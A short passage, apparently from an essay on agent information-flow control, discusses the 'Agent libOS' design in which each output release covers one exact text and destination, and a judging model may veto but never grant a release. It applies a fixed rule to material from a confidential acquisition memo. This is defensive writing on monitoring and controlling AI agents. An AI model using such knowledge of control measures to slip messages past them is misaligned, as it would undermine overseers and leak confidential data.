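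*Agent libOS* (2026) has a narrower rule. Each release is valid once, for one exact text and one destination, so if the agent changes a word, it needs a new release. A model that judges the text may veto the release or refer it to someone else, but can't grant it. This seems to me the right role for a semantic filter, since its mistakes can delay a message but can't let one out. The system can't control what recipients do with the text, and the paper doesn't claim noninterference.

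A fixed rule could cover nearly everything derived from the Norvale memo. Only the board and the lawyers may receive such material until the firm announces the purchase, when the memo's label changes to public. Exceptions before then, such as the advice about the team trip, are rare enough for a director to read each one carefully.
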